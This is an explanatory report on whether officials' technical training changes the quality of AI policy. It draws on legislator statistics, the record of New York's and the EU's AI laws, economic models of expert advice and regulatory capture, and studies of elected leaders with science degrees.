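# Does Technical Training Among Officials Change the Quality of AI Policy?

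## What is being asked, and how policy quality can be judged

Governments around the world are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and advisers often urge them to hire engineers and computer scientists for the work. China, whose top leadership once consisted largely of engineers, is a common example. The advice assumes that officials with technical training would write different and better AI rules. Whether that is true now matters for a good deal of lawmaking. In the United States alone, state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted about 100 laws (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*).

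Technical training here means a degree or working experience in science, engineering, mathematics or computing. An official is anyone who makes or prepares public decisions, whether an elected politician, a political appointee, a career civil servant or a specialist on an agency's staff. Policy quality means how well a rule meets stated tests, such as whether it achieves its aim, whether people can work with it, whether it lasts as the technology changes, and whether the public accepts it as legitimate.

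### Degrees, specialist staff and short courses

Technical capacity in government can mean very different things. A president or legislator with the authority to decide may hold a science degree, often decades old. An agency may employ specialists to test AI models or check a company's documentation, as the British and European AI bodies do, but these specialists usually advise rather than decide. A generalist civil servant may take a course of a few days and return to the same job knowing more of the terminology. A finding about one of these arrangements does not apply well to the others. For example, if cities with engineers as mayors had better roads, that would not be a reason to expect much from a two-day course on machine learning.

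Legislative procedures may matter more than what legislators personally know. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) compared legislators with a large sample of the public on how well they knew what policy proposals would cost or save, how much they learned from expert research, and how far their opinion of a proposal reflected its consequences. The legislators largely resembled the public. Their beliefs about fiscal effects were inaccurate and biased, but improved when they saw the research. By the time they voted on bills, their beliefs appeared accurate, which the study attributes to legislative institutions and processes. The study covered budgets, where analysts can quantify the effects of most proposals. The same procedures may help less with AI policy, because nobody can yet quantify the effects of most AI rules.

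AI expertise is a small part of technical training. A civil engineer can read a chart and knows what a safety margin is, but has no special knowledge of whether a language model that passed its tests will behave the same way in use. A government can employ many scientists and still be short of AI expertise. In April 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The office blamed uncompetitive pay for agencies' trouble recruiting and keeping specialists.

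### How many officials have technical training

Few American legislators have technical training, though the number depends on who counts as trained. Rutgers University keeps a database of state legislators with backgrounds in science, engineering or health care. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *2025 by the Numbers* (2025) reports that the database's March 2025 update listed 231 of 7,523 legislators, or 3.07%. Most work in health care. The lab lists 193 health professionals, including 65 registered nurses and 52 physicians, along with 72 scientists and 22 engineers.

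Those three groups add up to 287, not 231. Either the lab counted some people twice or one of the figures is wrong. Its breakdown by gender gives only 137 health professionals, which would bring the total to 231. The discrepancy affects the trend the lab reports, a fall of nearly 25% from 309 in September 2024. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *2024 By the Numbers* (2025) describes that earlier count, in which the three groups add up to 309. If the groups do not overlap in 2025 either, the true total is 287 and the fall is about 7%.

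Scientists and engineers together hold at most 94 seats, about one in eighty. The scientists include biologists, chemists and public health specialists as well as data scientists, so legislators with AI expertise must be rarer still. Six states had no scientist or engineer in the legislature: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wyoming. Legislators everywhere vote on subjects far from their own work, and some have started to use AI to prepare. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement* (Hult, 2026) describes Al Novstrup, a South Dakota representative who helps oversee a group of amusement parks and compares generative AI tools to the internet searches and books that lawmakers used before.

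The number of engineers in the US Congress more than doubles if they are counted by degree instead of occupation. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) counts by declared occupation and finds nine engineers in the House of Representatives and one in the Senate, plus two physicists, two chemists and a geologist. The U.S. House of Representatives Library's *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (2025) counts by degree and lists 21 in the House alone. Many members with engineering degrees evidently had careers in other fields. Lawyers are far more common by either measure, as 31% of House members and 47% of senators have a law degree and have practised law.

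### Selection effects and training effects

Suppose a study finds that legislators with engineering degrees vote more often than their colleagues for bills that require companies to test AI systems. Engineering school may have taught them that untested systems fail. That would be a training effect, a difference that the training caused. But cautious people may be more likely to choose engineering, or districts full of technology workers may both elect engineers and favour such bills. Either would be a selection effect, a difference that existed before the training or apart from it. The distinction matters to a government considering whether to teach engineering to other legislators, because doing so would change their votes only if the training caused the difference.

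Party is the easiest selection effect to see. Of the 21 engineers on the House Library's list, 14 are Republicans. When Rutgers launched its database, most of the engineers and health professionals in state legislatures were Republicans and most of the scientists were Democrats, according to Insider NJ's *Rutgers’ Eagleton Institute of Politics Launches First Public Database of Scientists*. Newcomers can lean heavily toward one party. Zimmer (2019), in *A Year After the Midterm Elections, Where Are They Now?*, counted 20 candidates for Congress in 2018 with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics; ten won, the vast majority of them Democrats. Democrats and Republicans also cite different research even when they work on the same issue, according to Northwestern University's *Science is used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025). A simple comparison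 of scientists with their colleagues would therefore be partly a comparison of Democrats with Republicans.

Researchers have two main ways around this. They can randomly assign officials to a course or briefing, which makes the groups alike on average before the training starts. They can't randomly assign degrees to politicians, so for elected leaders they often use regression discontinuity, which compares places where one type of candidate barely won with places where that type barely lost. The close result makes the places similar, but not the candidates. An engineer who narrowly wins also brings the temperament, family background and earlier career that led to engineering, so the estimated effect of having an engineer in office includes the effects of all of these.

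Technical training can also change a decision without improving it. An official with a computing background might replace a vague phrase such as "powerful model" with a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Companies could then tell more easily whether the rule covers them. Yet *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that such boundaries quickly lose relevance, because they leave out systems that produce the same worrying results by other means and cover systems nobody meant to regulate. A study that only counted technical terms in legislation would record the threshold as an effect of expertise but would not show whether it improved the policy.

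### Four tests of a rule

Scholars of public policy disagree about how to define success, mostly because people disagree about what policies are for. McConnell, in *Policy Success, Policy Failure and Grey Areas In-Between*, calls a policy successful if it achieves its proponents' goals and meets no significant criticism or has nearly universal support. This definition combines a question of fact with one of opinion. Compton, Luetjens and 't Hart, in *Designing for Policy Success*, judge a policy by its results, how its makers reached their decisions, its political support and how well it holds up over time. The OECD's *Applying Evaluation Criteria Thoughtfully* lists six criteria: relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. The tests of aim, workability, durability and legitimacy cover most of what these sources measure, but AI rules are hard to judge by any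 of them.

**Has the rule achieved its aim?** New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is one of the few AI rules old enough to judge. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have those tools checked for unequal results by race and gender. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial AI products. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. According to a compliance vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city agency reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The summary also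 reports that the agency received two complaints in two years, and that city staff correctly routed three of the 12 calls auditors made to the complaint line about the law.

None of this shows whether hiring became fairer. Under enforcement this weak, a well-drafted rule and a badly drafted one would look much alike, so it would be hard to trace the result to the training of the council members who passed the law. The missed problems suggest that skill mattered most among the staff who read the audits.

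**Can companies and regulators work with it?** The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages. Less than two years later, the EU amended it. The preamble of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concedes that late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the Act's definition of a "safety component" was too unclear for companies to work out whether their systems counted as high-risk. An engineer involved in the drafting might have caught the unclear definition, but technical training would not have prevented the delays. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education,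 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The most demanding parts of the Act are therefore still untried.

**Does it last?** The same amendment bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, where the provider intended that use or failed to take reasonable precautions. The EU says it added the ban because such systems have spread since it adopted the Act. This could mean that the Act was already out of date within two years, or that it adapted. Compton and colleagues would count adaptation in its favour, since their idea of endurance includes adjusting a policy as circumstances change. The European Commission says that it left the concrete technical solutions to industry standards and codes of practice so that the law could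 keep up with new technology. Those standards arrived late, so a choice meant to make the Act durable also made it less workable. Under the review clause, in the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must evaluate its own AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, by August 2028, report on the whole Act by August 2029 and assess enforcement by August 2031.

**Do people accept the policy as legitimate?** Only people who wanted a policy's goal will count reaching it as a success. McConnell gives the extreme example of the American programme that sent terrorist suspects to other governments. One of its architects declared the mission accomplished, while Amnesty International called it a violation of international law. Compton and colleagues studied 33 successful policies and found that including many interests in the design was pivotal, though a sample of only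 successes is weak evidence of what separates them from failures. If the finding holds for AI, an expert drafter who consults only other experts could write a rule that is more accurate but less widely accepted. Support also takes time to measure, because the test of a coalition is whether it survives changes of government.

Researchers can grade the text of rules without waiting for their outcomes. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) do this for seven countries and the EU in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They tie each score to the provision that supports it and state that the scores do not estimate enforcement or outcomes. New York's law shows how wide the gap between a rule's text and its effects can be. Forecasting those effects is also difficult. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that standard policy analysis assumes well-defined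 problems and stable models of cause and effect, and that AI changes too fast for these assumptions to hold.

### Technocracy and capture

Technocracy is rule by, or heavy reliance on, people chosen for expert knowledge. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) contrasts a technical view of policymaking, as a problem of reaching given goals, with a deliberative view, in which officials work out what to do through discussion. Technical training suits the task of reaching given goals, but it may be little help in deciding how much privacy to trade for security.

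Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry against the public interest. It is called information capture when the influence comes from controlling the facts and technical detail that regulators rely on. More training ought to protect against information capture, since an official who can check a company's figures depends less on the company. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that the expertise firms offer regulators is mixed with self-interest. How much this happens with AI is uncertain. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on federal AI policy and found that businesses supplied no more technical information than other commenters, although comments are only the visible part of lobbying. Technocratic capture is a different danger, in which a small group of experts steers policy by its shared assumptions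 and bypasses other interests and elected control. Hiring more people from the same few university departments and companies could make that worse.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody appears to have measured directly how officials' technical training affects AI policy. Rutgers researchers proposed a similar study in August 2024, in the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation*. They planned to send policy briefs to scientifically trained legislators, track the AI bills those legislators sponsored, and see whether their backgrounds influenced what they did. The lab's two 2025 articles on its database give head counts but no such results. Even if the study were completed, the researchers would still have to separate the effect of the briefs from the effect of the degrees.

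The evidence is indirect. Economists have built formal models of how an expert's knowledge changes a decision. Other researchers have compared elected leaders with and without science degrees, mostly on matters such as public spending and health, and have run trials that gave officials training or research findings. There are also case studies to draw on, including China's long history and the short record of the new AI safety bodies. The wording of AI rules, records of industry influence and surveys of AI experts concern AI itself, but they bear on the question less directly because they seldom isolate the effect of an official's training.

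## Models of how expertise changes a decision

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of decisions in which the person in charge knows less than the people giving advice. The models discussed here set out the conditions under which a better-informed official makes a better decision. They are not about AI, and they cannot show how much training matters in practice.

### Advice from a party with its own aims

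*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows a fact that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both, but the two want somewhat different things. The message affects them only through that action, and the receiver cannot check it. Under standard assumptions, the sender reveals only a range in which the fact lies, never the fact itself. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would exaggerate them, and the receiver would learn to discount them. Vague statements can still be credible, because the sender could exaggerate only by claiming a much higher range, which could push the receiver further than the sender wants.

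Suppose a regulatory official must decide how permissive to make a rule. The official initially knows only that the right level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The rule can also be set above 1, which is more permissive than would ever be right. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the level the official chooses and the right one. A firm knows the right level but wants the rule to be 0.1 more permissive than that.

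With no advice, the official does best by choosing 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Now let the firm send one of two messages, "strict" if the right level is below some cutoff *a* and "lenient" if it is above. An official who believes the message picks the middle of the range it indicates, which is *a*/2 after "strict" and (1 + *a*)/2 after "lenient". The firm has no reason to lie only if, when the right level is exactly *a*, it likes the two outcomes equally. Its preferred level, *a* + 0.1, must then be halfway between them:

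*a* + 0.1 = (2*a* + 1)/4, so *a* = 0.3.

The official therefore chooses 0.15 or 0.65. When the right level is 0.3, the firm wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. At any lower level the firm prefers 0.15 and at any higher level it prefers 0.65, so it tells the truth.

A third message would not be credible. For the firm to stay honest, each range must be 0.4 longer than the one below it, which is four times the gap between the firm's aim and the public's. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, but only 1 is available.

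Within a range of length *L*, the average squared error is *L*²/12. The expected loss with two messages is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Even biased advice removes almost two-thirds of the loss the official would face without advice. This is the best case; there is always another equilibrium in which the official ignores everything the firm says.

A trained official in the same position can see the right level but, because of a professional tilt, always sets the rule a distance *t* from it. The loss is *t*², so training helps only if *t* is below about 0.18. The trained official could be more biased than the firm and still do better than an untrained official who listens to the firm, because the trained official uses all of the information.

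Training looks less valuable when compared with self-regulation. If the firm set the rule itself, the loss would be 0.1², or 0.01, a third of the loss with the untrained official. A trained official would do better only with a tilt below 0.1. The comparison depends on how far the firm's aims are from the public's.

| Extra permissiveness the firm wants | Credible messages | Loss with an untrained official | Loss if the firm decides | Tilt below which training helps |
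|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | none of use | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.29 |

Once the gap between the firm's aims and the public's reaches 0.25, the firm's advice is useless. Training is therefore most useful where an industry's aims are far from the public's, and helps very little where they are nearly the same.

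The example overstates the trained official's advantage because it assumes the official knows the right level of an AI rule exactly, which nobody does. If the official's own estimate is typically off by 0.15, that error adds 0.0225 to the loss. An official who relies on the estimate alone then does better than an untrained colleague who listens to the firm only if the official's tilt is below about 0.09. With a typical error above 0.18, even an official with no tilt would do worse than that colleague. A civil engineer judging language models could easily have an error that large.

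The loss also depends on whether the expert decides or only advises. Suppose a staff specialist with a tilt of 0.1 reports to a minister who does not share it. The specialist is in the same position as the firm, so the minister will discount the advice in the same way. The loss rises from 0.01 to 0.031, even though the specialist is no less expert.

Training might also help officials check what firms tell them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of uncheckable talk, where lying carries no penalty, with models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In the worked example, an official who could verify evidence could treat silence as a sign that the strictest rule was right. The firm would then do better to prove the true level, whatever it was, so the official would not need to know it in advance. Verifying evidence requires less of an official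 than independent knowledge does, but the evidence must exist in a form that an outsider can check.

### Why officials become experts

Crawford and Sobel take the expert's knowledge as given, but Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why a civil servant would acquire it. In their model, a legislature sets an official's discretion, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's default. The official then chooses whether to make the effort to learn about conditions that will affect the outcome. Later the official can try to stay or can leave for a better-paid private job, and the legislature sets the discretion of anyone who stays, knowing whether that person has become an expert. Officials are either "zealots", who care about the policy itself, or "slackers", who care only about material rewards.

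Slackers never become experts, because they gain nothing from the knowledge and intend to leave. Zealots become experts if they have a good chance of keeping their jobs and expect the legislature to give them more discretion in return, which lets them move policy towards what they want. A short appointment is not enough, because Gailmard and Patty assume that the effort of learning outweighs its benefit to a zealot over a single period. The legislature ends up with either no experts or experts who have strong views. Gailmard and Patty call the second outcome "politicized competence". Neutral competence, the traditional ideal of the civil service, is possible in their model only if the officials who care about policy want the same things as the legislature.

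The tilt in the worked example may therefore be the reason the official was willing to learn, which would make it a selection effect rather than a result of engineering school. A government that turned away everyone with strong views about AI might also turn away the people most willing to study it.

Gailmard and Patty list several conditions under which nobody becomes an expert. Jobs may be too insecure, government pay too far below private pay, the learning too demanding, or officials' views too far from the legislature's. The same happens if almost every potential official is a zealot, because each can leave the learning to a successor. Nobody needs expertise when a policy's results are easy to predict, but the results of AI policy are hard to predict.

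The model applies to knowledge that is worth more inside government than outside, such as familiarity with an agency's records and procedures. Gailmard and Patty note that the wider labour market already rewards portable skills. Much AI expertise is portable, since someone who can test a language model for a regulator can also test it for the company that built it. The government's problem is then keeping its experts. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) conclude from a related model that agencies need quite different pay and promotion policies when private employers value what agency staff have learned.

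*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2013) models this competition for staff in finance. In the model, young regulators gain skills on the job, and the best of them move to banks in mid-career. During financial booms, banks draw the best workers away from regulation and misbehaviour increases. If the AI industry works the same way, agencies will lose their most capable staff while the industry is growing fastest, and training more officials will partly subsidise the companies that later hire them.

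### Weak agencies and complex industries

Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, model how low capacity in an agency weakens politicians' control over it as well as causing mistakes. When politicians delegate to a capable agency that dislikes a law, the agency can still achieve the permitted outcome closest to its own wishes, so the threat of punishment keeps it within the law. A weak agency often misses the outcome it aims for. To be safe, it would have to aim well inside the legal limits, far from what it prefers, and it might still end up outside them. At some point, trying to comply is no longer worth the effort.

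Standard advice about delegation, such as giving more freedom to officials who share one's aims, is unreliable when the bureaucracy is weak. Harsher penalties do little to change the behaviour of officials who cannot reliably do what the law requires. Huber and McCarty also find that politicians with weak bureaucracies have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or the courts, so the weakness can persist.

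New York City's hiring law fits part of this account, because more precise drafting would not have helped the city's staff find the problems they missed. Technically trained legislators may achieve little by writing a demanding AI rule for an agency that cannot apply it. Training is only part of capacity, which also includes budgets, management and records. In a companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, Huber and McCarty criticize research on the output of the US Congress for concentrating on political preferences and neglecting long-term changes in capacity.

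Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models a legislature deciding whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm understands what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about this only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy area, the closer the result is to what the firm wants. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less effort into regulating itself, for fear that the agency will use what it learns to impose rules the firm dislikes.

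Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, stress that in McCarty's account policy can favour industry even when regulators sincerely pursue the public interest. The result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. An industry-friendly rule therefore does not prove regulatory capture. Moss and Carpenter add that complexity does not always tilt policy towards industry, and they cite American drug regulation as a case where the information that regulation produces outweighs the problem. Drug companies must run trials and submit the results before selling a drug, so the regulator has evidence to check.

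Developers of advanced AI hold most of the records of how people use their models and many of the test results, so McCarty's assumptions fit them fairly well. A degree in computer science would not give an official access to those records. McCarty proposes, as quoted by Moss and Carpenter, that agencies develop careers and education "more autonomous from the regulated industry". His model also gives a reason not to divide an industry among several regulators, since each would have less capacity and might depend more on the industry.

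Another option is to write rules that need less expertise. After the 2007 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up large banks or restrict what they could sell, while others wanted regulators with more capacity and power. The second approach appears to have won in the Dodd-Frank reform of 2010, according to McCarty's *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013). Weber's *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (2012) argues for the first, structural approach. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a flat ban on certain uses, which officials could often enforce without judging a company's technical claims.

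Officials' own competence matters more directly in models where they worry about looking foolish. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, by Schnabel and Hakenes, describes banks that search for arguments against tighter regulation. A sophisticated bank can more easily produce arguments that the regulator does not understand, and a regulator who is unwilling to admit this gives in to the bank. In a related model by the economist Clare Leaver, summarised in the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*, firms complain about tough decisions but not about generous ones. Less able regulators therefore tend to be generous, because they know they are more likely to be wrong. More able regulators are more willing to be tough, because a tough decision that proves right is the best evidence of their competence. If these models are right, training would change how willing officials are to oppose firms,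 as well as what they know.

### How training may shape what officials notice

These models assume that everyone agrees on what the decision is about. In the worked example, the official and the firm use the same scale and disagree only about where on it to stop. A rival claim from sociology holds that training shapes what people count as a problem in the first place. An engineer looking at an automated hiring tool may notice that its error rates differ between groups, while a labour lawyer may notice that rejected applicants cannot find out why they were turned down. Better data on error rates would not bring the lawyer's problem to the engineer's attention. The professional tilt in the example cannot represent this difference, because the lawyer's problem is not on the scale.

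The legal scholar James Kwak applies a similar idea to industry influence. In what Kwak calls cultural capture, regulators absorb an industry's view of the world so thoroughly that they believe they serve the public by advancing its agenda. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, write that this works through "assumptions, lenses, and vocabularies". They call it capture only when there is evidence that firms deliberately set out to shape opinion and that the public was harmed as a result. An outlook that officials picked up at university would not normally meet that standard, even if companies benefited from it, and would be closer to technocratic capture. The two can overlap, however. The economist Luigi Zingales asks whether special interests have captured academic economists. If so, agencies that relied on those economists for neutral expertise would adopt their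 bias.

The political scientist Robert Putnam tested part of the sociological claim in a 1977 article, *Elite Transformation in Advanced Industrial Societies*. He started from the "technocratic mentality" that theorists had described. People with this outlook believe that technical analysis should replace politics. They distrust politicians and political institutions, have little sympathy for the openness and equality of democracy, and see political conflict as misguided or contrived. They prefer practical arguments to moral or ideological ones, and they care more about technological progress and material output than about social justice. Putnam then used interviews with senior civil servants in Western Europe to compare the attitudes of those who had studied different subjects.

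Putnam's results supported the theory only in part. Officials trained in natural science and engineering fit the profile better than those trained in the social sciences. This suggests that the field of study matters, and a government that hires economists may get a different outlook from one that hires engineers.

The difference could arise because people who dislike political argument are more likely to choose engineering, or because engineers work in ministries where they see less of it. Putnam also measured officials' attitudes, not the rules they wrote. The interviews took place about half a century ago, long before any government employed specialists in modern AI.

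### Predictions that evidence can test

If training gives officials knowledge of their own, they should depend less on industry. Their rules should follow companies' submissions less closely, especially where companies' interests differ most from the public's. McCarty's model implies that this will not happen if companies remain the only source of facts, so the prediction assumes that trained officials also have access to data.

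Research on American judges shows one way to test for such an effect. Baye and Wright examined antitrust cases in federal district and administrative courts from 1996 to 2006. Decisions were significantly more likely to be appealed when they involved complex economic evidence, and significantly less likely when the judge had basic training in economics. This is what one would expect if training helps a generalist weigh evidence from interested parties. But the parties choose whether to appeal, and they may have been more reluctant to challenge a trained judge. Judges who sought out the training may also have already differed from the others.

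If the sociological account is right, technical training shifts officials towards measurable goals. The rules they write would contain more thresholds, tests and error rates, and less about matters such as consent or the right to an explanation. In the economic models, by contrast, training leads officials to pursue the same goals more accurately. The text of rules could help researchers distinguish between the two accounts.

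Training should also have little or no effect where experts lack authority. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials acquire expertise only if they expect discretion in return. Crawford and Sobel's model still allows an adviser without formal power to inform a decision-maker who wants nearly the same thing, though in the worked example that influence shrinks as their aims diverge and disappears once the gap reaches 0.25. A government could therefore double its engineering staff without changing its AI rules if the people who make the final decisions have different aims from the engineers.

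## Studies of elected leaders with science and engineering degrees

Formal models don't show how much an official's training matters in practice. Economists and political scientists have studied this by comparing places whose elected leaders had different educations. Most of these studies measure effects on economic growth, public spending or deaths, and none covers AI rules. Many also compare graduates with non-graduates, which provides little evidence about technical training because lawyers count as graduates too.

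### How regression discontinuity works

Regression discontinuity uses close elections to find comparable towns. Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini (2025) explain in *The Demographic Impact of Leadership* that if rain on election day or a late news story can tip a close race, then chance largely decides which towns get which type of mayor.

A researcher first picks out elections in which the top two candidates differ in the trait of interest, such as an engineer running against a lawyer. Each town then gets a score, *M*, equal to the engineer's share of the vote minus the lawyer's. The score is positive where the engineer won and negative where the engineer lost. Next, the researcher plots the outcome, such as deaths, against the score and fits one line to the towns on each side of zero. The estimated effect of electing an engineer is the gap between the two lines at zero. A single equation can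 do all of this:

*Y* = *α* + *τD* + *βM* + *γDM* + *ε*

Here *Y* is the outcome and *D* is 1 if the engineer won and 0 otherwise. The line for the lawyers' towns has slope *β* and height *α* at zero. The term *γ* lets the slope differ for the engineers' towns, and *ε* is everything else that affects the outcome. The term *τ* is the gap between the two lines at zero.

For example, suppose engineers lost to lawyers by 8 points in one town and by 4 in another, and an epidemic later killed 60 and 80 people per 100,000 in those towns. In two other towns, engineers won by 4 and 8 points, and 80 and 100 people per 100,000 died. Average deaths were higher under the engineers, at 90 against 70. But within each pair of towns, deaths rise by 5 for each extra point of the engineer's margin, perhaps because epidemics are worse in crowded towns, where engineers are also more popular. Extending each pair's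 trend line to a margin of zero gives 100 deaths per 100,000 under a lawyer and 60 under an engineer, so the method's estimate is that electing an engineer prevented 40 deaths per 100,000.

That conclusion could be right, since the method is meant to remove influences such as crowding. But none of the four towns had a tied election, so the answer depends on both lines staying straight all the way to zero. With so few towns, a single unusual one could also change the answer completely.

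Researchers must also decide how close a race has to be to count. A narrow window leaves too few towns for a precise estimate, but widening it adds towns that differ in many other ways. Researchers usually use a formula to choose the window, then repeat the analysis with other windows. They also check that the towns' earlier characteristics, such as income, do not jump where the margin of victory is zero, and that one type of candidate does not win suspiciously many of the closest races.

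These checks compare only the towns, so the candidates may still differ in ways other than their degrees. If voters generally prefer graduates, a non-graduate who nearly ties with one probably appeals to them for another reason, such as long experience or persuasiveness. Mattioli and colleagues therefore treat a degree as a marker for several traits and do not claim to measure the effect of university education itself.

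### Leaders with more education

Close elections are less useful for studying presidents and prime ministers because there are so few of them. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) instead used deaths in office, with data on more than 1,000 political leaders between 1875 and 2004. When a leader dies of natural causes, the timing has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards may reflect the change of leader. They found that growth was higher under more educated leaders. A blog post also titled *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011) quotes the main figures. Growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the death of a leader with a postgraduate education, and by 0.05 points after the death of a leader without one.

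The postgraduate group includes leaders with law degrees, so this is not evidence about technical training. Even if the timing of a death is random, which countries choose highly educated leaders is not, and those countries might suffer more from any sudden change of leader.

In 2016, the political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu disputed the general claim that politicians with college degrees perform better. According to Mattioli and colleagues, the two found only limited and often ambiguous evidence for it. Mattioli and colleagues reply that Carnes and Lupu studied routine times and that education may matter more in a crisis.

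Evidence from Brazil supports the sceptics. Bastos and Sánchez (2024), in *The effects of educated leaders on policy and politics*, applied regression discontinuity to municipal elections, using data from 2000 to 2008. Highly educated mayors spent public money differently but did not achieve better results on a variety of measures. The estimates suggest that these mayors even harmed local economic growth and children's health, and voters were no more likely to re-elect them. Researchers who looked only at budgets would have found that education changed policy, and might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

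Mattioli and colleagues found the opposite in Italy during the COVID-19 pandemic. They studied 2,545 municipalities where one of the top two candidates for mayor had a university degree and the other did not. For each municipality, they estimated how many people would have died without the pandemic and subtracted this from the actual number of deaths. Counting all deaths avoids relying on official COVID figures, which depend on how much testing an area did.

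During the first wave, from March to early May 2020, municipalities with graduate mayors were 15.5 percentage points (about 22%) less likely to have any excess deaths. They had 60.3 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 residents, a reduction of about 65%. These differences did not appear in the first six weeks of 2020, before the pandemic took hold, which suggests that deaths in the two groups of municipalities were not already following different trends. The result also held when the researchers excluded races in which the candidates differed in gender, age, experience or political leaning.

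The researchers found no statistically significant effect in the second wave, from autumn 2020 to spring 2021. They suggest this was because policies had become more alike by then, and national and regional governments had taken over more of the response. If they are right, a leader's judgement matters most when a problem is new and nobody has yet issued instructions.

The timing of the first wave complicates that explanation. Italy extended its lockdown to the whole country on 9 March, two days before the start of the period in which the researchers counted deaths, and kept it until 3 May. Mayors had limited control over the main restrictions when most of these people died. Some of the dead had caught the virus before the lockdown, and mayors could still inform residents and organise local services. Even so, a reduction of almost two-thirds is a lot to attribute to these powers.

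### What leaders studied and where they worked

*Leaders' Education and Economic Liberalization* (Li, Xi and Yao, 2016) examines whether the subject of a leader's degree is related to economic liberalisation. It compares heads of government in nearly 140 countries from 1960 to 2005, using an index that rises when a country opens its trade, finance or product markets to more competition. The index is based mainly on laws and regulations, so this is a rare study of how leaders' education relates to the content of rules.

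Countries liberalised more under leaders with higher education, and the effect was strongest for leaders who had studied economics or natural science. Li and colleagues checked whether countries already reforming had simply picked more educated leaders, and found that neither earlier growth nor earlier liberalisation predicted a leader's education. They also looked at the five years before and after leaders died in office. Liberalisation increased strongly when a more educated successor took over but did not reverse when the successor was less educated, possibly because reforms are hard to undo once businesses depend on them.

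The result for leaders who studied economics is easy to explain because economics courses teach the case for open markets. Physics and chemistry courses do not, but leaders with science training may have been more willing to listen to economists, or may have appointed them. Li and colleagues suggest that educated leaders choose advisers with similar backgrounds, and cite the Chicago-trained economists who designed reforms in Latin America. They could not test this directly because their data cover only heads of government. The index also does not measure policy quality, because liberalisation can help or harm a country depending on how the government carries it out.

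Work experience may matter as well as education. Li and colleagues cite Dreher and co-authors (2009), who found that leaders who had worked in business increased economic freedom, as measured by the security of property rights. They also cite Göhlmann and Vaubel (2007), who found that central bankers who had risen within the bank preferred lower inflation than former politicians did. Both findings fit a professional tilt, in which a career affects officials' goals as well as their knowledge. Neither shows whether the career produced the preference or attracted people who already held it.

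In *Political Science?*, Goodwin (2015) examined how British members of Parliament (MPs) voted on a science policy law, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 2008, which covers fertility treatment and embryo research. If scientific training ever affects how legislators vote, the effect would likely appear on a law like this. Goodwin found no strong evidence that MPs with a scientific background voted differently on any part of the legislation.

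Final votes may be a poor measure of how scientific training affects policy. The Conversation's *Stacking parliament with scientists isn't the only way to improve policy* notes that much of Parliament's influence on policy happens behind the scenes. An MP who persuades a minister to correct a faulty definition before the vote has changed the law, but the voting record won't show this if the MP then votes for it along with everyone else. The embryo law also raised moral questions that a biology degree does not answer.

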